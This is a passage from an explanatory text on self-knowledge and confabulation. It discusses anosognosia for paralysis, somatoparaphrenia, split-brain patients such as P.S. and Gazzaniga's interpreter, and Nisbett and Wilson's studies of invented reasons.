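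Doctors often grade the condition on a four-point scale. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis in answer to a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after an examination demonstrates it, and 3 if they do not admit it even then. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in *Restoring awareness*, describe a study that followed 58 people with right-hemisphere damage. They report that 38% were unaware of their paralysis after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, give the same figures for one week and six months, but 32% for three days.

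### The comparator model

Many researchers explain claims like C.C.'s with a model of how the brain controls movement. Suppose you reach for a cup.

1. You intend to reach, and your motor system prepares a command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command goes to a predictor, which works out what the movement should feel like.
3. A comparator checks this prediction against the feedback from your arm.
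4. If the two differ enough, the comparator produces an error signal, which can correct the movement and tell you that something went wrong.

Another assumption of the model is that awareness of moving depends mainly on the prediction, and that feedback matters only when it conflicts with the prediction. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, cite some evidence for this from experiments in which healthy people did not notice small differences between the movement they intended and the one they made. If a paralysed person's brain still predicts a movement but produces no error signal, the person could believe they had moved.

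The account of unnoticed visual loss in the previous sections also relies on a missing error signal, but there the missing signal only leaves an old belief in place. In the comparator model, the prediction can also produce a new belief, such as C.C.'s belief that she had touched the finger.

Researchers disagree about which part of the process fails. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients form no intention to move, so their brains predict no movement and the arm's stillness causes no mismatch. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed that patients do intend and predict the movement, but the feedback that would correct them is missing or neglected. Anna Berti and her colleagues also think the intention is intact, but locate the damage in the comparator. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that Heilman's proposal can explain why a patient fails to notice the paralysis,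 but not easily why the patient claims to have moved.

### Do the patients intend to move?

The first physiological evidence supported Heilman's account. When a healthy person moves one arm, the chest muscles on both sides contract. In 1994 Gold and colleagues asked a patient with anosognosia to squeeze a device with his weak hand, and neither chest muscle contracted, though both did in the comparison patients. But the patient could apparently still squeeze the device a little, so critics doubt that he counts as a case of anosognosia for complete paralysis.

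Later experiments found signs of an intention to move. In 2007 Berti and colleagues asked a patient to reach with her paralysed left arm, and a muscle at the back of her neck contracted on that side. Garbarini and colleagues used a task in which blindfolded people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, movements that normally interfere with each other. When three patients with anosognosia were asked to draw circles with their paralysed hand, the lines they drew with the other hand became more oval.

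Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis tested whether patients could still plan a movement of the paralysed arm. They showed people a handle, half pink and half yellow, at different angles and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. They compared the answers with how people actually grasped it, using the good hand as a mirror image of the paralysed one. The answers matched about 80% of the time both in eight patients with anosognosia and in ten who knew they were paralysed, while 22 healthy people did better. Losing the ability to plan movements therefore cannot fully explain anosognosia.

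Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) report the most direct test, with four paralysed patients who had anosognosia and four who did not, in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*. Each patient saw a realistic rubber hand and took it for their own left hand. The researchers told the patient to move the hand, said an experimenter would move it, or gave no reason to expect movement. On some trials the rubber hand stayed still. The patient then had to say whether their left hand had moved.

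The patients with anosognosia were more likely than those without it to say that the still hand had moved, but only when they had been trying to move it. When they expected the experimenter to move it, they could see that it hadn't moved, so they probably weren't ignoring that side of space or generally bad at noticing contradictions. The patients without anosognosia did not claim to have moved the still hand in any condition.

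The reported test statistic, U = 16, is the highest possible value for two groups of four. If each patient contributed one score, every patient with anosognosia made the error more often than every patient without it. Chance alone would produce that result in 1 in 70 experiments. On that reading, the effect was very consistent, but the published probability of less than 1 in 1,000 is too low for a test on eight patients.

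Some patients notice their paralysis when they try to move. One man, NS, had been unaware of his paralysis for more than a year when he strained to lift his left arm and said with surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving". In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, three of 12 patients became more aware of their paralysis when they attempted an action. These patients seem to register the failure at least briefly, so their main difficulty may be retaining or using what they learn.

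### Damaged areas and disconnected networks

Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, looked for brain damage that distinguishes patients who deny their paralysis. They compared 17 patients who had left hemiplegia, neglect and anosognosia with 12 who had left hemiplegia and neglect but knew they were paralysed. They also examined one patient who had anosognosia without neglect. Denial was associated with damage to areas that plan and produce movement, especially two premotor areas, and to the cortex that receives sensations from the body.

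Berti and colleagues suggest that the brain may monitor a function in the same network that carries it out. This would help explain why some patients deny that their arm is paralysed but admit that their leg is. Each limb could have its own comparator, and a stroke could damage only one of them.

A larger study suggests that damage to motor areas is not enough to cause anosognosia. Pacella and colleagues analysed brain scans from 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes and a paralysed or nearly paralysed left arm. On the four-point scale, 95 scored 2 or 3 and 79 scored 0. The researchers mapped each person's damage, estimated which long-range fibres it had cut, and compared the two groups, adjusting for age, the size of the damage, neglect, memory and other differences.

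Anosognosia was associated with disconnection in three systems. One prepares and monitors movements. The second is part of the limbic system, which contributes to emotion, memory and thinking about oneself. The third directs attention to things that matter. Damage to connecting fibres and grey matter together predicted anosognosia better than damage to either alone, and no single system fully accounted for it. Pacella and colleagues conclude that anosognosia requires both a fault in monitoring movement and difficulty in recognising what matters and revising beliefs.

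The researchers inferred the disconnections from the location of the damage and did not measure them in the patients. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used a similar indirect method and also found that several networks were involved. The lesion-network study described earlier also suggests this, since it linked unawareness of weakness to memory regions as well as motor ones.

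### What patients know but do not say

Many patients who deny their paralysis behave as if they know something about it. Some insist that they can walk but stay in bed without complaint. Others say that the arm is not moving because "it has a cold". Still others admit the paralysis but then try to get up.

In a 2004 study, Marcel, Tegnér and Nimmo-Smith found that patients' answers can depend on whom the question is about. Some patients overestimated how well they could walk in their present state, but recognised the problem when asked how well the examiner would walk "if I was in your present state". Some also admitted more when asked whether the arm was ever "naughty" than when asked whether it was weak. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* likewise reports that patients can remain aware of the paralysis from a third-person point of view.

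Other evidence comes from how patients act rather than what they say about the paralysis. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which patants responded to a target while a distracting word was on the screen. Words connected with paralysis slowed them down, but emotionally neutral words did not. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, five of the 12 patients approached tasks in a way that did not fit their claims about what they could do.

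One possibility is that these patients consciously experience their paralysis, but the experience is cut off from the rest of their consciousness. Edoardo Bisiach and Berti suggested something like this. Bayne replies that conscious experiences normally have wide effects on what people say and do, so a cut-off experience poorly explains knowledge that affects so little of what these patients say and do. Some patients may know that they can't walk to the shop but not conclude that a leg is weak. Others may have information about the paralysis that never becomes conscious.

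If Bayne is right, this evidence does not count against the inner-awareness principle, because knowing that an arm is paralysed is not an experience. A slow reaction to the word "paralysed" shows that the word has some special significance for the patient, but not that the patient feels something without noticing it.

### A patient who saw herself on video

In 2009 Fotopoulou, Rudd, Holmes and Kopelman described a 76-year-old woman, LM, who abruptly recovered awareness of her paralysis. She had no movement on her left side but said she could walk and clap. She also remembered walking around the ward and washing and dressing herself, none of which she had done.

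The researchers filmed her while they questioned her. When they asked her to reach for the examiner's hand with her left hand, she used her right hand and then fell silent. She admitted using her right hand, but did nothing when they asked her again to use her left. They then showed her 90 seconds of the film. According to Besharati and colleagues, she said straight away that she had not been very realistic and that watching it had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis a month later.

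Patients usually go on denying the paralysis when an examiner moves the arm to where they can see it, so how LM saw herself probably mattered. On film, she saw herself from outside, as she would see another person. She was also not trying to move while watching, so no prediction of movement could compete with what she saw. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, because she never became unaware again. The film also replayed her own answers, and she may have learned as much from hearing them as from seeing her arm.

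*Another perspective on anosognosia* describes two more patients with severe anosognosia whose awareness also improved after adapted versions of the method were used. These results are promising, but many patients recover without treatment, and three cases without a comparison group cannot show how often the method works.

### Motive, delusion or faulty monitoring

LM's case also lends some support to motivational explanations, on which patients deny the paralysis because it is too painful to accept. She later said that she had kept hoping she could move, and her mood worsened once she knew that she couldn't. But one would expect anyone who has just learned that they are paralysed to be sad, whatever had kept them from knowing it before.

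Selectivity counts against this explanation here, as it does for blindness. It is hard to believe that a motive explains why a patient would admit that a leg is paralysed but deny that an arm is. Cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system and connected brain areas, can also make some patients briefly aware of their paralysis, and it is not obvious why it would make the truth easier to bear.

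Another common objection is that anosognosia usually follows damage to the right hemisphere, and so accompanies paralysis on the left side of the body, although paralysis on the right is surely no less upsetting. This objection has weakened. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* concludes that the condition is less rare after left-sided damage than researchers had assumed. Left-sided strokes often impair language, so earlier studies may have missed patients who could not answer an interviewer's questions.

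A defender of the motivational explanation can add a neurological cause. Perhaps people can deny a paralysis only if brain damage has removed the immediate evidence of it. The motive could then lead a patient to deny that an arm is paralysed but not that a leg is, because a working comparator still detects the leg's failures to move. This answers the objection from selectivity, but the motive no longer explains the condition by itself.

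The result resembles the two-factor theory of delusions, which Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart applied to anosognosia in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*. In a later version of the theory, in *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* (2024), the first factor is damage to the motor control system. When patients try to move the arm, they have no immediate experience of failing, and perhaps an illusory experience of succeeding. But they have plenty of other evidence of the paralysis, such as dropped objects and falls. The second factor prevents them from using this evidence to reject the belief that they can move the arm. It could be a problem with memory, error detection, working memory or the control of thought.

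One recovered patient shows what the first factor may be like without the second. When an examiner asked her to raise her arm, she answered, "It feels like it's rising, but it's not." She had an illusion of movement but could correct it, much as someone knows a stick in water only looks bent.

The theory also explains why patients can deny one loss and admit another. Someone who has a general difficulty in revising beliefs will still know that their leg is paralysed if they experience its failure directly. The theory's weakness is that so many impairments could be the second factor. LM is a difficult case because her scores on tests of memory and executive function did not change when she recovered her awareness. If an impairment in one of those abilities had prevented her from recognising her paralysis, it was still present when she did recognise it. A defender could say that the video provided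 evidence clear enough to overcome the impairment.

The comparator model explains less about what patients believe between attempts to move. It can explain why C.C. said she had touched the finger, but not why LM remembered walking around the ward, or why a patient who has fallen out of bed several times still expects to walk. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, gave 26 people with right-hemisphere strokes a task to study such beliefs. Their findings link anosognosia to a failure to revise beliefs about what one will be able to do, and revising those beliefs involves more than noticing whether a movement has just occurred.

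The best explanation of persistent denial therefore probably combines faulty monitoring of movement with poor revision of beliefs. A wish to be well may make belief revision worse in some patients. The relative importance of the two factors may also vary between patients, since some notice the failure whenever they try to move and others never do.

### What the patient is wrong about

C.C. was wrong about her arm but, as with H.S., it is less clear whether she was wrong about her experience.

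On one reading, C.C. felt her arm move. Bayne suggests that she may have had imagery of the bodily sensations that normally accompany clapping, just as H.S. may have had visual imagery of scissors. The recovered patient's description of her rising arm supports this reading, and so does an experiment in *Illusory movements of the contralesional hand in patients with body image disorders* (2004). The researchers asked ten people with right-hemisphere damage what they felt when they moved their right hand. For two of them, the movement produced a very clear sensation that the left hand was moving. If C.C. had a sensation of this kind, she was aware of a real experience, and her mistake was to trust it as a guide to whether her arm was moving.

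Alternatively, C.C. may have had no sensation of movement and relied on her intention. People seldom check whether their arm has moved as they intended. If you have just decided to press a light switch and someone asks whether you pressed it, you may say yes without recalling how it felt. C.C. would then have been right that she had tried to touch the finger, and would have inferred from this that she had succeeded. Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015), in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*, argue that normal intentions can lead to false beliefs about movement when the brain cannot check its predictions against feedback. This could happen with or without an illusory sensation.

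The rubber-hand experiment does not decide between the two readings, because the researchers asked whether the hand had moved, not whether it felt as if it had. The lack of sound when C.C. claimed to be clapping doesn't decide between them either, because the silence would normally puzzle both someone who felt their hands meet and someone who had only concluded that they were clapping.

As with H.S., neither reading conflicts with the inner-awareness principle. First-person authority about experience is at risk only if a patient says that the arm *feels* as if it is moving when it feels like nothing at all. Doctors could ask about this directly, but in standard interviews they mostly ask what the arm can do or has done.

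### F.B., who felt touches on a hand she said was her niece's

Some patients say that a paralysed arm is not their own, a delusion called somatoparaphrenia. It often occurs with anosognosia, but *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who disowned a limb while aware of their paralysis. Knowing whether a limb works and recognising it as one's own therefore seem to be separate abilities.

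*Feeling touches in someone else's hand* (Bottini, Bisiach and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman, F.B., who believed her left hand was her niece's. She reported almost no touches when the examiners said they would touch her left hand, but she did report them when the examiners said they would touch her niece's hand and then touched the same place. When they asked how she could feel touches on someone else's hand, she agreed that it was strange and explained that her niece was absent-minded and kept leaving the hand on the bed, so F.B. looked after it until the next visit.

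In 2009 Caleb Liang and Timothy Lane used her case against Rosenthal's higher-order theory. Their argument has four steps:

1. On Rosenthal's theory, a sensation is conscious only if the person has a thought that represents that very person as having it.
2. F.B.'s sensations of touch were conscious, since she felt and reported them.
3. F.B. represented these sensations as belonging to her niece.
4. So a sensation can be conscious although the person does not represent it as their own, and the theory is false.

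Rosenthal cannot easily reject the first step, because he wrote earlier that being aware of a state as someone else's "would plainly not make it conscious". In a reply published in 2010, he rejected the third step instead. F.B. said the *hand* was her niece's, but she never said the *sensation* was. People can feel sensations in places that are not part of their body. Someone who taps the ground with a cane can seem to feel the contact at the tip, and an amputee can feel pain where a leg used to be. Neither thinks the sensation belongs to anyone else.

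F.B.'s words favour Rosenthal's view. She found it strange that she could feel touches on that hand. It would not have been strange for her niece to feel touches on the niece's own hand, so F.B. presumably took herself to be the one who felt them.

Lane and Liang (2010) replied that cases like somatoparaphrenia still show that a person can be consciously aware of a mental state without representing themselves as its owner. That may be true, but showing it requires a patient who disowns a sensation, and F.B. disowned only a hand. In *Cotard syndrome, self-awareness, and I-concepts*, Gennaro also holds that higher-order theory can accommodate somatoparaphrenia.

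### Owning an experience and being aware of it

Billon and Kriegel, in *Jaspers’ Dilemma*, generalise the argument by considering the claim that every experience has "for-me-ness", meaning that the person experiences it as their own. Higher-order, self-representational and acquaintance theorists have all defended versions of this claim, so a patient whose experiences did not feel like their own would be a problem for all of them. Billon and Kriegel think that Rosenthal's reply is plausible for patients like F.B. but does not cover patients whose reports are about mental states rather than limbs. Some people with schizophrenia say that other people's thoughts have been put into their minds, and people with depersonalisation say that their own pains feel like somebody else's.

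Billon and Kriegel offer two ways to defend for-me-ness without dismissing what these patients say. The first is that the experience has everything a normal one has, plus a feeling of alienness. Patients who complain of inserted thoughts would then be noticing this added feeling. This explanation fits inserted thoughts fairly well but depersonalisation less well, because patients with depersonalisation often complain that something has gone.

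The second is that the alien state is not an experience, although the patient is consciously aware of it. Billon and Kriegel imagine a device in your brain that detects your unconscious attitudes and announces them in an inner voice. You would hear the voice say that you hate someone, but the hatred would remain unconscious, and the voice would seem alien even if you knew that the hatred was yours. This reply preserves the claim about for-me-ness, but it has a serious drawback, as Billon and Kriegel admit. It allows a person to be aware of a mental state in a way that seems immediate even though the state is not an experience. The reply also seems wrong for a pain that hurts.

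F.B.'s case is easier to understand if we separate four questions about a touch on her left hand:

- **Whose hand is it?** She said it was her niece's, and she was wrong.
- **Where did she feel the touch?** She felt it on that hand, and she was right.
- **Whose sensation was it?** It was hers, and nothing she said denies this.
- **Was she aware of the sensation?** She was, since she could report it.

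The inner-awareness principle concerns only the last question. A person could be aware of a sensation and get every other answer wrong.

The touches F.B. did *not* report are closer to a test of the principle, because they would be a counterexample if she felt them without being aware of feeling them. Bottini and colleagues suggest that the instruction about her niece briefly removed a conflict between her belief about the hand and her ability to perceive touches on it. On this explanation, she felt nothing until the instruction changed. But she may instead have taken the examiners literally. If they asked about touches on her left hand and she believed that the hand on the bed was not hers, she could have felt a touch there, been aware of it, and truthfully said that nobody had touched her hand. An examiner could check this by asking whether she felt anything anywhere, without saying whose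 hand it was.

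## Split-brain patients who invent reasons for what they did

F.B. explained the hand on her bed with a story about an absent-minded niece. Split-brain patients, who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain surgically cut, sometimes give explanations of their own actions that are just as sincere and just as false. The experimenter often knows the real cause, having prompted the action with a picture or a written command.

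### How to show a picture to one hemisphere

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons cut it to keep severe epileptic seizures from spreading between them. A callosotomy cuts only this band, while a commissurotomy also cuts smaller bundles that join the hemispheres. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues point out in *Split-Brain* (2020) that the full operation is now rare, so researchers have few patients left to test.

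As hemianopia illustrates, each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, whichever eye they come from. Normally the corpus callosum then carries the information to the other hemisphere. To test a patient after the operation, an experimenter asks them to look at a dot and then flashes a picture to one side of it for about a tenth of a second. The picture vanishes before the patient can move their eyes towards it, so only one hemisphere receives it in any detail.

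Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, but in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. Doctors can check this before surgery with the Wada test, in which they briefly disable one hemisphere with a drug and see whether the patient can still talk. A split-brain patient can therefore usually name a picture shown on the right but not one shown on the left. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees the word "hot" flashed on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog", draws a fire with the left hand, and never mentions a hot dog.

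### P.S., the chicken claw and the snow scene

P.S. was a right-handed boy who had his first convulsions, which started in the left temporal lobe, at about age two. They returned when he was ten, and in January 1976 a surgeon cut his whole corpus callosum. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, report that his right hemisphere could not produce speech but had more language than anyone had found in a split-brain patient's right hemisphere. He could understand words flashed on his left and answer questions about them by arranging letters with his left hand.

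Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe P.S.'s best-known test in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed two pictures at once, a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. P.S. then had to point to the cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Both were good choices, since a shovel is useful in snow.

When the experimenters asked why he had picked these cards, P.S. answered that he had seen a claw and picked the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He was right about the chicken but almost certainly wrong about the shovel, because the snow scene, not the chicken shed, explains his left hand's choice. Gazzaniga and LeDoux stress that he gave the chicken shed as the plain reason for his choice, not as a guess.

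P.S. gave similar answers when the experimenters flashed commands on his left. After the command "stand up", he stood, and when asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, call this pure confabulation, because the command was not available to the hemisphere that controlled his speech.

These answers have a more charitable interpretation. The task was to find cards that fitted the pictures, and a shovel does loosely fit a chicken. P.S. may have looked at the card under his finger and truthfully said how it was connected with the claw. He would then have been justifying his choice without claiming to remember how he made it. The remark about stretching is harder to interpret this way, since a need to stretch either made him stand up or did not. In both tests, though, the question "why?" implied that he had a reason, just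 as the examiner's questions to H.S. about her scissors implied that she saw them.

### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga hypothesizes that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that uses whatever information reaches it to explain what the person does and feels and fit it into a single story. In P.S., this information included the claw, the sight of his left hand on the shovel, and general knowledge about chickens, but not the snow. His explanation for choosing the shovel was the best one available from that information, and nothing marked it as less reliable than his true explanation for choosing the chicken.

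Gazzaniga and LeDoux drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why people invent these reasons. In that theory, people find it stressful when events do not match their expectations, and they try to remove the mismatch. P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not set out to do, and giving a reason relieved the tension. The broader proposal, as LeDoux and colleagues recount in their history, was that such stories help people keep a sense of having one mind although many separate brain processes control what they do.

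A guessing experiment gives the hypothesis some support that does not depend on patients' explanations. In *The left hemisphere's role in hypothesis formation*, Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga (2000) had split-brain patients predict where a stimulus would appear when the order was random but one place was more likely than the other. If the stimulus appears at the top three times out of four, someone who always guesses "top" will be right 75% of the time. Someone who looks for a pattern and guesses "top" on three trials out of four will be right about 63% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The patients came close to this second strategy when they used the left hemisphere, and close to always choosing the more likely place when they used the right.

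That result fits the idea that the left hemisphere looks for order even where there is none, but it does not show that the same process produced the story about the chicken shed. Gazzaniga's evidence for the interpreter also comes from only a few patients, and P.S. was unusual among them. Still, it is hard to explain his answers without some process of this kind, since something must have produced the story.

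### One subject or two?

What P.S. was wrong about depends on whether the subject who explained the shovel was the same one who saw the snow. A subject here is whoever has an experience, and two experiences belong to one subject if they are part of one point of view. P.S. may have been one subject, or there may have been two subjects in one body.

LeDoux and colleagues argued in 1977 that P.S. had two conscious minds. They asked him questions aloud, saying "blank" in place of the key words, and then flashed those words on his left. For example, they asked "Who blank?" and flashed "are you". P.S. could not say what the flashed words were, but he spelled "Paul" in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. He also spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl, "Sunday" for the next day, and "automobile race" for the job he would choose. When asked aloud about a job shortly afterwards, he said he would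 be a draftsman.

He also rated words from "good" to "bad" on a seven-point scale, and his ratings were consistently more negative when the words appeared on his left. About a month later, in a similar test with 16 words that mattered to him personally, his ratings for the two sides were identical for 12 words and differed by more than one point only for "dope". LeDoux and colleagues report that he was calm on the day the ratings agreed and hard to manage on the day they did not. With only two days to compare, that may be a coincidence.

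The spelled answers are good evidence that information in P.S.'s right hemisphere could guide personal, unrehearsed answers even though it was unavailable to his speech. Concluding that a second person was answering requires a further inference. LeDoux and colleagues warned that P.S. shows what can exist rather than what normally exists. They added that other patients, whose right hemispheres had little language, had given no comparable evidence of consciousness there. Later work has made Gazzaniga more confident, and Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) hold that there is ample evidence for two independent streams of consciousness after the surgery.

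The patients' ordinary lives suggest otherwise, since patients say they feel unchanged and their families deal with one person. On a second description, there is one subject whose experience is divided. P.S. would have experienced both the claw and the snow, but never together. *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (2017) proposes a model of this kind, in which the patient is one conscious agent with unintegrated visual perception. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

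On a third description, the patient's experience is still unified, and only the exchange of information between the hemispheres is limited. When healthy people track several moving dots, they seem to follow those on the left with the right hemisphere and those on the right with the left, with little exchange between the two. Yet they have the impression of seeing all the dots at once. Perhaps a split-brain patient likewise has a single visual experience but can no longer compare some parts of it or put them into words. Some philosophers have proposed compromises, such as the view that the patient consists of two subjects who share some of their experiences.

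A game that Donald and Valerie MacKay played with another patient, Joe, illustrates how hard it is to choose. They flashed a digit on his left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower, until he said the right one. This looks like one person helping another, but de Haan and colleagues note that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the pointing helped him find the word.

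### Pinto's experiments and the replies

According to textbooks, split-brain patients can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. According to Oxford University Press (2017), this claim rested on qualitative observations, and nobody had measured how much it matters where a stimulus appears and how the patient responds. Yair Pinto and colleagues measured this in *Split brain* (2017), with two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut.

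The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) describes some of the tests. Patients watched a screen on which objects appeared in various places, and had to report whether there was an object and where it was. In another test they had to name the object. As earlier researchers had found, they could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But wherever an object appeared in view, they could report its presence and location, whether they answered with either hand or in words.

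The patients' accuracy on harder tasks did depend on which side the stimulus appeared. One patient was much better at matching pictures on the left and much better at matching pictures to words on the right, however he responded. If two subjects each controlled one hand, the left hand should do better with pictures on the left, and the right hand and speech should do better with pictures on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception is divided but consciousness is not. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, have since argued that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

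Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres could be exchanging clues through the body, a process they call cross-cueing. If the eyes or facial muscles move very slightly when a light appears on the left, both hemispheres can register the movement, which indicates roughly where the light was. Such movements could also signal which of a few familiar objects had appeared. The patients had had years since their operations to learn cross-cueing.

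An older experiment shows how easily cooperation between the hemispheres can be mistaken for unity. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a patient and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words in his mind. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he did not draw a tall building. Each hemisphere had apparently drawn its own word in turn, so the words were combined only on the paper.

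Other researchers point to the connections deep in the brain that surgeons leave in place, some of which carry visual information between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has some control over the upper arm on its own side. This could help explain why patients point equally well with either hand, but not why they can answer in words. Downey argues that when a patient has learned cross-cueing as a skill, the cues are part of what unifies their experience, not just a way to imitate unity.

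All these mechanisms concern how information gets from one hemisphere to the other. That alone does not settle how many subjects there are, because two people can share information by talking, and one person can fail to connect two things they have seen. Pinto's results count against the textbook picture of a speaker who is blind on the left. They also suggest that patients who said they "saw nothing" there may have meant that they could not identify what they saw. But the results do much less to rule out two subjects who coordinate well.

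De Haan and eleven coauthors, including Pinto and Volz, agreed in their 2020 review that the evidence is insufficient. In one test they propose, a patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, while a scanner read the answer from each hemisphere separately. Two independent subjects choosing at random would agree only a quarter of the time. Unrelated choices would be strong evidence against a single mind. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, since two subjects with the same memories may have the same tastes. P.S.'s ratings for 12 of 16 words were identical.

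### What a centimetre of spared fibres can do

Bekir and colleagues studied a patient, BT, whose surgeon had left about one centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back, in a part called the splenium. They compared him with three patients whose surgeons had cut all of it. The splenium is thought to carry visual information, so they expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but to fail with touch and language.

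In the tests, the patients had to say how many fingers an examiner held up on the left or right, name objects they held while blindfolded, show on one hand where the examiner had touched the other, copy patterns with coloured blocks, and make hand gestures on command. For most tasks, Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected if they did better than chance when one hemisphere could do the whole task, but no better than chance when the task required both.

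The patients with complete cuts showed disconnection. BT, who kept a small remnant of his corpus callosum, showed none in any domain. Such a remnant can apparently carry much more than the kind of information usually assigned to it. The amount of surviving tissue is therefore a poor guide to how divided a patient will be, and researchers have reason to check scans before treating a patient's unified behaviour as evidence about complete separation.

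BT had also had more time to adapt. The researchers first tested him 70 months after his operation, while the other three were 6, 26 and 34 months past theirs. Nobody had tested him earlier, so it is unclear whether the remnant was sufficient from the start or became so as his brain reorganised. Bekir and colleagues use "functional unity" to mean only that a patient shows no disconnection in such tasks. The tests do not directly address whether BT is two people, though it would be odd to suppose that he is.

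### What P.S. was wrong about

Nobody could scan P.S.'s corpus callosum in this way in 1976, but his failure to name the words on his left shows that little detailed information was crossing to the hemisphere he spoke with. If there were two subjects, the one who talked about the chicken shed had no experience of a snow scene. He saw the claw and said so, and was wrong only about why his left hand had pointed to the shovel. He could not have learned the reason through inner awareness of his experience, because none of his experiences caused the pointing.

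The case bears on the inner-awareness principle only if a single subject both experienced the snow and left it out of his explanation. Critics might then say that he had an experience he was unaware of. But leaving the snow out of an explanation is not the same as denying having experienced it, and if P.S.'s left hand could spell the name of his favourite girl, it could perhaps have spelled "snow". He might therefore have been aware of the snow and able to express this with his hand but not in speech. Spelling "snow" would not prove that he had experienced it, just as GY's correct guesses do not prove that he sees, but it would make it hard to insist that he was unaware of an experience he did have.

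So P.S. is a poor counterexample to the principle whichever description is right. His case is stronger evidence against the idea that people know directly why they act. He explained choosing the shovel as easily as he explained choosing the chicken, and he apparently could not tell that only one of the explanations was true.

### Carruthers's inference to everyone else

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that ordinary people are in much the same position. In *How we know our own minds* (2009) and *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people learn about their own judgements, decisions and intentions with the faculty they use to understand other people. It interprets behaviour, circumstances, and whatever the person is perceiving, feeling or imagining, including the words of their inner speech. In outline, the argument from split-brain patients goes like this:

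1. When P.S. says that he stood up because he needed to stretch, he is interpreting his own behaviour.
2. He does not notice that he is interpreting. It seems to him that he simply knows.
3. So the impression of simply knowing one's own reasons is no evidence that one does.
4. Everyone needs a faculty for interpreting people anyway, and it can be turned on oneself.
5. Unless there is good evidence for a separate faculty of introspection, we should assume that people know their own decisions and judgements by interpretation.

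The third step is convincing if P.S.'s explanations felt to him like ordinary self-knowledge. Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols questioned this in a 2009 commentary on Carruthers. They argued that people who confabulate typically show low confidence, whereas people reporting their current thoughts are usually sure of them. P.S. did not sound hesitant about the chicken shed, but no one seems to have measured his confidence.

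Even if the third step is right, the conclusion does not follow from it alone. P.S. had to interpret because the operation had cut off the information he needed. Someone in an unfamiliar dark room has to guess where the furniture is, but that does not show that people guess when the lights are on. Most of Carruthers's opponents accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but think they also have a more direct way of knowing their own minds when the information is available. Carruthers answers that the second method is an extra assumption, and that people with intact brains make the same kinds of mistakes. The argument therefore depends on how often healthy people invent reasons, and about what.

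### Stockings, detergents and swapped photographs

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 people in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The stockings were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have made a difference.

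In another study, students memorised a list of word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but rarely cited them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

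Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead explain those judgements with common-sense theories about what usually causes what. The explanations are right when the theories happen to be right. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who only read about a situation give much the same explanations as the people in it.

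It is hard to show that any one person was wrong about their reasons. If 20 students in 100 said "Tide" after learning the word pairs, about 10 of them would have said it anyway, and for those 10 their mother's use of Tide may well have been the real reason. The people who compared stockings probably examined them from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on the last pair. They could then be right that its position as such did not matter to them, although they were wrong to praise its knit.

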